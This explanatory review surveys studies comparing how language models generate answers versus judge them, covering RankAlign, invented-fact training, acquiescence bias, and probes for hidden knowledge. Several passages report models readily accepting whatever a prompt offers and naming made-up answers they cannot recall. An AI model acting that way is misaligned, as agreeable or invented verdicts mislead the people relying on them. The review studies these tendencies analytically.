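Checking only the answer a model gives leaves out the other answers it might have to judge. A model that grades other systems' work, for example, has to judge many answers it would never have written. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compare generating and judging over a whole set of candidate answers, using the model's probabilities instead of its final verdicts.

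They convert each probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *y*, the two scores are:

generator score = log [P(*y* | *x*) ÷ (1 − P(*y* | *x*))]

validator score = log [P(Yes | *x*, *y*) ÷ P(No | *x*, *y*)]

The generator score uses only the first token of the answer. The researchers calculate the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

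For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on categories such as "poodle" and "mammal", 0.58 on finding synonyms, 0.19 on trivia, and 0.06 on predicting the last word of a passage. A high correlation is harder to achieve on the last two tests because they contained only correct answers, so the scores couldn't correlate just by both being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at correct answers on the first two tests, those correlations also fell, to 0.55 and 0.33.

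Simple agreement can rise while this correlation falls. Rodriguez and colleagues applied a version of consistency fine-tuning to Gemma-2-2B on the synonym task. The model then accepted 93.4% of its own top answers, up from 41.5%, but the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.55. They counted every "yes" as agreement in this comparison, so the model may have just become more likely to accept any answer.

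Their own method, RankAlign, trains the validator to put candidates in the same order as the generator. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, *w* and *l*, where the generator finds the answer in *w* clearly more probable. In most experiments, "clearly" meant at least 12 times as probable. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ[log P(Yes | *w*) − log P(Yes | *l*)], where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

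(The full version multiplies the difference by an adjustable constant.) Suppose *w* is the pair "olives, fruit" and *l* is "poodle, mammal". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for olives and 0.6 for poodles, the loss is about 1.10. Swapping the two probabilities reduces it to about 0.41. But leaving olives at 0.3 and lowering poodles to 0.15 would reduce the loss by the same amount, even though poodles are mammals, because the loss depends only on how the two scores compare.

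RankAlign raised Gemma-2-2B's correlations to 0.94 on categories, 0.77 on synonyms, 0.60 on last words and 0.57 on trivia. The average rise in correlation was 0.318, which matches the mean of Gemma's four gains. The paper's abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8% on average, but the figure is not the share of the gap that was closed.

### Which ability should follow the other?

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's order. The correlations improved less on every task, and the one for synonyms fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The researchers suggest that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated (closer to how often answers are right) because generation is close to what a model learns when it first trains on text. Judging depends more on the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which can make probabilities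 less reliable. Another possible reason is that it is probably easier to shift the probability of one word, "Yes", than to rearrange the probabilities of thousands of possible answers.

More agreement between a model's generation and judgment scores did not always mean better judgment. Before training with RankAlign, a small Llama model with assistant training accepted 64% of the correct trivia answers. Afterwards it accepted none, although the correlation between the two sets of scores had risen from 0.19 to 0.65. Its judgment scores ranked the answers more like its generation scores did, but they were all low. A different cut-off would recover some of the correct answers, but the model's plain yes-or-no verdicts were useless for checking them.

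On the category task, training Gemma's generator to follow its validator was better for accuracy than the reverse. It raised the generator's accuracy from 84% to 90%, because the validator was already very good at this task. Training the validator to follow the generator slightly reduced the validator's ability to separate right categories from wrong ones, from 0.97 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

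Three of the same researchers later questioned whether the two scores should match at all. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator should accept both, but a good generator will still use "heart attack" far more often because it is the more common name. Similarly, a model that knows all the noble gases will name helium more readily than oganesson.

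To separate how common an answer is from whether the model treats it as correct, they imagine a rational agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, unless someone asks for a wrong one. For such an agent:

P(valid) ÷ [1 − P(valid)] = [P(*y* | asked for a correct answer) ÷ P(*y* | asked for an incorrect answer)] × *r*

The factor *r* compares how readily the agent would give *y* as a wrong answer, if it believed *y* was wrong, with how readily it would give *y* as a right answer, if it believed *y* was right. The researchers can't measure *r*, so they assume it is close to 1. Suppose a model writes "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 6% of the time when asked for the correct term, but 0.6% and 0.06% when asked for an incorrect one. The model is 100 times as likely to write each term when asked for the correct one, so the two terms' corrected scores are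 equal.

Another correction, which takes less computation, divides the answer's probability by its probability without any question. With no extra training, this raised the correlation for Gemma-2-9B from 0.32 to 0.50 on categories and from 0.16 to 0.44 on following detailed writing instructions. Part of the apparent contradiction between answers and judgments therefore came from differences in how common the answers are. But on programming problems, this correction lowered the correlation for a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, from 0.34 to 0.22, while the correction based on asking for incorrect answers raised it to 0.39.

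When the correction was built into training, the generator could improve by following the validator. On programming, the chance that Gemma-4-31B scored a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, and its judgments didn't get worse. This method also used some solutions already marked right or wrong, but ordinary training on such solutions reached only 85%. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the validator was stronger than the generator, so the results don't show that a generator should follow a weaker validator. They also didn't test whether the model's most likely answer improved.

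### When judging is no easier than answering

Other experiments suggest that models can be poor judges of work they can produce well. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading, summaries, common sense and logical inference. Each task had two versions, one that involved writing a response and one that involved choosing among several. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing responses but worse at choosing them. This was true of both models on seven datasets.

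The "paradox" is therefore a comparison with people. It doesn't show that GPT-4 chose less accurately than it wrote, because writing and choosing were scored differently. A written response counted as a success if human raters found it acceptable, while a choice had to match one reference answer.

Difficult wrong options lowered GPT-4's accuracy much more than people's. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, it was correct every time if the wrong option came from an unrelated article, but only 19% of the time if the wrong option differed in a few details. To make the harder options, the researchers swapped names and other details in the article and had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. People wrote the correct summaries, so GPT-4 may have chosen the wrong ones because they matched its own writing style.

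West and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they asked GPT-4 to write text under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in fixed positions. The model was often better at judging whether its text followed the rules than at following them. This fits the idea of a computational gap, since checking a word's position takes less work than composing a sentence around it.

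Scoring the two abilities on the same answers makes the comparison fairer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 models produce several answers to each question. The generation score was the accuracy of one answer picked at random, and the discrimination score was the accuracy of the answer the model picked as best. The models included Llama 2 and 3, Phi-3, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tasks were school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions.

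Choosing rarely helped. These are the accuracies for three of the models, first for a random answer and then for the chosen one.

| Model | Mathematics | Trivia | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% → 8.6% | 37.1% → 20.2% | 30.5% → 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3% → 76.4% | 67.1% → 69.2% | 65.7% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% → 94.3% | 79.9% → 80.1% | 77.4% → 79.1% |

The only two statistically significant improvements in the experiment were on trivia, where GPT-3.5 gained 2.1 points and Llama 2 70B gained 3.2. Extra examples and step-by-step reasoning made little consistent difference to the Llama 2 chat models. The strongest models did tend to gain slightly from choosing.

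The gains could be small even if the models judged well, because even a perfect judge can't choose a right answer when all the answers to a question are wrong. Suppose a model gives several answers to each of 100 questions, and all of them are right for 75 questions, all are wrong for 15, and half are right for 10. Choosing at random would get 80 questions right on average and choosing perfectly would get 85, so the largest possible gain is 5 points. Jiang and colleagues don't report the largest possible gain, so it's hard to tell whether the models judged poorly or rarely had both right and wrong answers to choose between.

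The models did much better at choosing the right answer when the wrong options were easier to spot, as "Banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. For trivia, the researchers replaced wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided wrong answers by 100. The advantage of choosing an answer over generating one grew on both, by a large margin on trivia.

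Jiang and colleagues suspected that training models to predict the next word might favor generation over judgment. They tested two models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, that had been trained partly to restore missing passages. On trivia questions, these models were 5.8 and 4.2 points more accurate when choosing among answers than when generating one. This is some evidence that the training objective matters, but the two models' training data also differed from that of the others.

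### Contradictions in newer models

Later tests have moved from single facts to general concepts. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it in a separate query whether its answer fit the concept. Models contradicted themselves in between 1% and 32% of cases. The paper reports double these rates (0.02 to 0.64), so that a score of 1 represents guessing.

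*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) used 12 tests and 491 concepts to measure how often ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their own answers. On its scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had written as valid, but 0.67 for examples they had written as invalid, perhaps partly because models tend to accept what a prompt offers. They averaged −0.08, slightly worse than chance, when they had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognize the reasoning as incomplete.

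In another test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, and then tried to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The model may have answered badly, or it may have left one of the original options correct when it rewrote the question, and the tests don't distinguish between the two. Random variation explains only a small part of the contradictions. When the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, about 92% of the runs gave the usual result for that test.

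Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with the models' tendency to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. In their statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake.

The pattern held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. With only ten models, some other trait could explain the pattern. One candidate is a tendency to accept incomplete explanations as complete, since the association weakened substantially when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning. A model with this tendency may also give a patient roughly the right advice, omit the warning about when to seek urgent care, and find nothing wrong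 when it checks its answer.

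## Why do models learn to recognize a fact before they can state it?

Outsiders rarely know how often a model's training data mentioned a given fact, which makes it hard to say why the model's answers and judgments disagree. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts, teaching them to open models, and testing the models as they learned.

### Teaching models invented facts

The 150 facts fall into six categories, with 25 in each: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. A language model wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". The researchers trained eight models on these 1,500 sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and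 Llama 3.2 families. All eight had already had assistant training.

After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers asked the models open questions ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and, separately, whether a proposed answer was right. The training sentences contained no questions or verdicts, so the models couldn't learn the tests from them. The researchers asked about each proposed answer twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would score 50%.

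They define one measure for each ability. For a subject *x*, a relation *r* and the right answer *y*\*, generation utility is the probability that the model produces the right answer:

U_G = average over facts of P(*y*\* | *x*, *r*)

Verification utility is the probability that it gives the right verdict, where *ỹ* is a wrong answer and α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

U_V = average over facts of [(1 − α) × P("true" | *x*, *r*, *y*\*) + α × P("false" | *x*, *r*, *ỹ*)]

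This is the first section's score, before the correction for trivial strategies. For the invented facts, the researchers set α to ½, so U_V is the balanced accuracy.

The false statements in this experiment were fairly easy to reject. They paired an invented cure with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria, so a model could reject them just by knowing how doctors treat the disease. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because it isn't clear whether one imaginary drug cures another imaginary disease. The models' accuracy on these false statements barely changed during training, so verification improved because the models accepted more of the true ones. A model could do that if the two invented names had merely become familiar, and the test doesn't show whether it would reject a different invented cure for Axzazari.

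### Learning, forgetting and replacing a fact

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. Generation usually caught up with more passes through the sentences, and did so faster in the larger models. The smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended.

The gap didn't show up in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a sentence of *T* tokens, the loss is

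loss = −(1/*T*) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token *T* | all earlier tokens)]

The loss fell steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. This is probably because the loss falls whenever the right answer becomes more probable, but a model states the answer reliably only once it is more probable than all the alternatives combined. If the probability of the first token of "Hoibalbali" rises from one in a million to one in ten, the loss on that token drops from 13.8 to 2.3, but the model still starts with something else nine times out of ten. The loss is also averaged over ordinary words such as "a cure for", and it can't measure verdicts because the training sentences contain none.

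Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts. Verification declined more slowly and then leveled off, remaining higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts. This time the loss on the original sentences did track generation, rising as generation collapsed, but it kept rising after verification had leveled off. A gap between generation and verification can therefore mean that a model has partly learned a fact or partly forgotten it.

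In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every sentence about a fact with a new one and resumed training. When asked open questions, the models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. When asked to verify, they accepted both answers. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong. News reports also often announce a change without saying that the old fact no longer holds.

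Accepting both answers can be correct, since a disease can have two cures, but it is clearly a mistake for the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States on which only one song holds each rank. Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with false claims about who held a rank. Some claims named a random song from the top ten, and others named a song that had held the same rank up to five weeks earlier or later. The models failed to reject the same-rank songs more often, especially when the song had held the rank just one week earlier or later. After adjusting for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejecting a same-rank song were lower than for a random song by about 42% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash.

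Both models accepted songs that had reached the rank in earlier weeks and songs that reached it a week later. Confusion about dates would explain both kinds of error. The acceptance of outdated answers could explain only the earlier songs, though GPT-5.4's errors did lean towards those.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

The companies behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 don't disclose their training data, so Davidson and colleagues chose topics that people write about to different degrees. They asked about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, which the press covers heavily, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which few people discuss after the draw. The questions covered 100 trading days, 50 games and 40 draws for each year from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by changing the price by 2% or less, the score by 1 to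 10 points, or two of the five main lottery numbers.

The results followed the same order as in the training experiment. The models could neither state nor verify the oldest and least covered facts. They could verify facts with somewhat more coverage but often couldn't state them, and they could do both for the facts with the most coverage. They reached this last stage earliest for stock prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

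This would be expected if verifying a fact takes less exposure than stating it, but the researchers inferred exposure from the topic and date rather than measuring it. Partial knowledge could also produce a gap on these questions. A model that has learned only which team won can reject a false score that reverses the result, but it needs both numbers to state the score.

Davidson and colleagues show what the gap means in practice with a dispute between Alice and Bob over the score of a 2013 game, in which Alice is right. For games from around that time, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If its verdicts on the two proposed scores are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

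| Alice's true score | Bob's false score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score about 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. It accepts both about 10% of the time and neither 17.6% of the time, which leaves the dispute unsettled. The verdicts may not be independent, but given how often the model accepts each score, the chance that it accepts only Alice's must be between 68% and 80%, and the chance that it accepts only Bob's must be between 0% and 12%.

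Verification helps here because Alice gave the true score. If she and Bob had both been wrong, the model would have accepted at least one of their scores about 23% of the time, again assuming independence.

Asking a second model would help less than expected because the models' errors overlap. On stock prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false price 3.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

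### A readiness to say "yes"

GPT-5.4 accepted true statements more reliably than it rejected false ones, on average across all three topics and all years. The table gives these averages for three sizes of model from each company, at the "low" setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
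| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

The smaller models are distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate larger ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap, since the difference between balanced accuracy on verification and accuracy on open questions grows from 28 to 39 points for GPT-5.4 and from 18 to 31 for Gemini. However, these figures aren't corrected for guessing. GPT-5.4 nano's balanced accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, so its 39-point gap isn't evidence that it recognizes anything. The smaller Gemini model's verification accuracy is 17 points above chance, compared with 33 for the larger one. The smaller models did worse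 at both tasks, and the raw gap grew because generation accuracy fell further.

The two smaller, distilled Gemini models were also biased toward "yes". They were 14 and 22 points better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally good at both. All three GPT-5.4 models had this bias, at 18 to 20 points.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how many open questions any of the models answered correctly, although Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering improves recall. The extra reasoning did change how models judged statements. GPT-5.4 mini accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted fewer true statements (63%, down from 78%) and rejected more false ones (63%, up from 56%), which removed its bias toward accepting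 statements but lowered its balanced accuracy. In both cases, more reasoning seems to have changed how readily the model said "yes" more than what it knew.

Some verdicts didn't come from memory. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to judge the numbers from a 2002 lottery draw, it reasoned that statements in prompts like this one usually match the data they come from, and accepted the numbers. In another reply, it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up to test it. Every model always gave a verdict, even GPT-5.4 nano, which declined most of the open questions on the less covered topics.

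The question format may contribute to such biases. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that phrasing questions as yes-or-no significantly changed the models' responses.

### Why recognition may need less exposure

People who can't recall an answer often predict that they would recognize it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. Some theories of human memory treat recall and recognition as partly separate processes. Calderon and colleagues compare their models' results with the feeling of knowing, but they don't claim that language models remember as people do.

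Davidson and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for models, which is that a verdict has only two options, while an open answer competes with everything else the model could write. Suppose a few exposures raise the probability of the right cure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, while a wrong cure stays at 1 in 10,000. The right cure is now 100 times as likely as the wrong one, yet the model gives it in only 1% of its open answers. Longer answers are harder because the model has to get every token right. If an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it produces the whole answer only 24% of the time. A weak association between two names could therefore be enough for a verdict but not for an answer, although a model doesn't reach a verdict by comparing these probabilities directly.

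*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) includes a test close to this example. Some small models could name almost no book authors or company founders, but they still tended to assign a higher probability to the right name than to a random wrong one. This comparison is easy because the wrong names are random, and in the weakest cases the models may have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured exposure more directly by counting how often the name of each person, place or other entity appeared in the public training data of OLMo 2, a family of models. They then wrote multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would get 25% right.

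| OLMo 2 model | Frequently mentioned entities | Entities mentioned once | Events after the models' release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 87% | 54% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion | 88% | 61% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 68% | 44% |

Ye and colleagues found that a single mention was often enough for a model to pick the right answer, which they describe as "recognition-over-recall". Their main results don't include open questions about the same facts, so the size of the gap between recognition and recall is unknown. They also counted mentions by exact name, so they may have missed other ways of referring to the same thing.

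The last column shows how well a model can do without any exposure. The researchers kept only questions about later events that all three models had failed to answer in 11 open-ended attempts each. Even so, the largest model chose the right option 44% of the time, presumably by ruling out implausible ones. This probably also explains some of its success on entities mentioned once.

Models can also be biased toward "no". The smallest OLMo 2 model correctly answered 76% of questions on academic topics from its training data and about a third of questions on events it had never seen. When it judged its own answers, it was right only 28% of the time on the academic questions but 61% to 66% of the time on the others. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 24% and 66% to 67%, so the model was probably rejecting nearly all its answers.

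The direction of a question also matters, as in the earlier example of Oasis and the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for any of their 13 models and were easier for nine. The models had apparently learned the connection but had trouble producing it in the less familiar direction.

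In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with invented celebrities, and an exception to it. They trained six open models on sentences that put either the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") or the description first ("The composer of… is called Uriah Hawthorne"). The table shows the range of the models' scores when they had to supply or choose the name that matched a description.

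| Order in the training sentences | Open question | Multiple choice, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

(The open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply.)

The name-first results are good evidence that recognition can depend on more than how familiar a name is. All the options came from the same set of invented people, so the names were about equally familiar, yet the models usually picked the right one.

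The description-first results reverse the usual gap, since the models could produce the right name but did no better than chance when picking it from a list. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name from the list, but they had learned to get from descriptions to names and not the other way round. One model chose Xavier Pendleton and wrote that he had composed the symphony it had learned was Uriah Hawthorne's. So recognition doesn't always come first, and whether it does depends on whether the options prompt the model to search its memory in a direction it has learned.

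### A factual benchmark with no gap

Song and colleagues concluded that there is no significant gap on factual questions. They reasoned that a model can answer a trivia question only if it has learned the fact, and then checking the answer adds little. Five other model families showed the same near-zero gains described earlier for the Qwen-2 models. Across 21 models, filtering a model's own answers changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.8 percentage points.

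Davidson and colleagues reply that they would expect such a result after enough exposure, when generation has caught up with verification. But Song's models answered only 6% to 46% of the questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A model that averages 46% could still know some facts well and have never learned the others, with few in between, but neither group tested this.

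A better explanation is the difference noted earlier, that Song's models judged only their own answers. Each model produced 128 answers to every question, and the researchers scored them by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and kept the best-scoring ones. This can't help if the right answer is hardly ever among the 128. Suppose a model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time, and its verdicts are as good as GPT-5.4's on the basketball scores. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

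(0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.12) ≈ 0.7%

Filtering therefore gains about half a percentage point, even though the model would settle most disputes in which someone else proposed the right answer.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models must have answered some questions correctly part of the time. If a model gets a question right in half its attempts, the same checker would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. Song's models gained far less than that, so they must have been poor at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

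One possible reason is the scoring method. Song and colleagues found that, for some models, the probability of "Correct" was an unreliable guide on mathematics problems. Another possible reason is that models have particular trouble detecting their own errors. Even when Lu and colleagues had their checkers reason step by step, self-checking brought the smallest gains. When one model checked another's work, it accepted more wrong answers if the two models' solutions were similar. A model may therefore recognize a fact when someone else supplies it but fail to find it among its own guesses.

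Even so, the results with invented facts show that limited exposure alone can cause a gap. The added training contained only plain statements and didn't reward the models for persuading or pleasing anyone, yet they learned to accept the facts before they could state them. If a model makes up a cure and later accepts the right one, that isn't evidence that anything encouraged it to mislead. But limited exposure doesn't explain why a model that can't recall the cure names one anyway.

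## Is the right answer stored in a model that answers wrongly?

Davidson and colleagues knew which facts their models were trained on because they planned the training sentences. For ordinary facts, researchers have to infer whether a model has stored the right answer from its replies or internal activations, and the result depends on what they accept as evidence. One team ranks candidate answers using scores taken from inside the model. Another shows the model the text in which the fact originally appeared, and a third repeatedly rewords the question.

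### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

One wrong reply is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, because the model might give the right answer on the next attempt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how a model scores many possible answers to the same question. They pair each right answer with each wrong one and count how often the right one scores higher:

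K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

If K is 1, every right answer outscores every wrong one, since ties count as failures. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the researchers used only one wording per question to save computation.

K depends on the score. Three of the scores they tried use only the model's output probabilities: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). The fourth comes from a probe that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and the answer. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

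average K with the probe > highest average K with any output-based score + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

The team tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They chose these four types because each has too many possible answers for a model to guess well. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it wasn't among the samples.

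The probe gave the highest K for every model and question type. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5) with the probe than with the best output-based score. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so the models ranked answers better when judging them than when generating them.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers.

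| Answer | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

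Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When answers are ranked by the probability that Gemma writes them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs, although Gemma answers "BMW" about three times in four and didn't produce "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

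But K measures only the ranking. The probe's highest score is 0.465, so a checker that rejected everything below 0.5 would reject every answer, including both right ones. With the same cut-off, P(True) would accept both right answers but also "BMW" and "BMW Group". This question is also easy to get right for the wrong reason, because both right answers contain "Volvo", which appears in the question. A rule that favored answers repeating a word from the question would score 8/8 too.

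### How much does the trained probe add?

A probe learns from examples, so some of what it detects might come from its own training rather than from the model. Gekhman and colleagues took precautions against this. Their probe is linear, so it only weighs and adds up activations. They trained it on 2,000 questions that didn't overlap with the test. They chose questions the model could answer and paired each right answer with a wrong one, sampled from the model with more randomness. If they had used whatever the model happened to answer, the probe might have learned to distinguish questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't, which wouldn't help to rank several answers to one question.

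The probe is therefore unlikely to have learned the test facts. It could still have learned what right answers to these four types of question tend to look like, since the training questions were of the same types. The probes that Yang and Jia trained on different question sets were poor at judging answers that a model had just given. The comparison with P(True) is also uneven, because only the probe was trained on marked answers, 4,000 of them. A fairer test would be to train the model to judge answers, using the same 4,000 marked answers, and measure how much of the gap remained.

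The probe improved accuracy only modestly. When the models chose the most likely word at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Picking the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for picking the answer with the highest overall probability. The samples included a right answer to 44% of the questions, and the probe picked a right answer for just over half of those. Gemma had the largest hidden-knowledge gap but gained the least, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama had the smallest gap and rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. A large gap may therefore reflect poor output-based scores more than a good probe.

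The best evidence for hidden knowledge comes from the 56% of questions on which all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Chance can't explain this because a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first among so many. The spouse questions alone produced about 315,000 different answers across the three models, or more than 200 per question.

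Another possible explanation is that the probe favored well-formed names. The reference answers came from a database, while the others came from sampling, which sometimes produces odd results such as "BMW engines" as the name of a company. Adding plausible but wrong names from the same database would test for this. The result is also hard to use in practice, since someone who doesn't know the right answer can't add it to the list.

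### Completing the source text

Calderon and colleagues test for stored facts using only a model's replies, so they can include models whose activations aren't public. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. A model answers every question eight times, and the question's grade is

g = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two prompts that include the source text, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions without that text. The researchers tested knowledge both with and without thinking (text the model generates before its answer). They tested encoding only without thinking, so that the model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

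The table shows the results for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoded and recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.7% |

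Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. But without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking let them recall more than half of these. Across the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This difference is good evidence that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has encoded.

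Size helped with encoding more than with recall. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts not encoded fell from 86% to 24%, but the share encoded but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were particularly hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63% from the least-visited pages and 85% from the most-visited. Most of the difference for this model was therefore in recall, although researchers have usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to missing knowledge.

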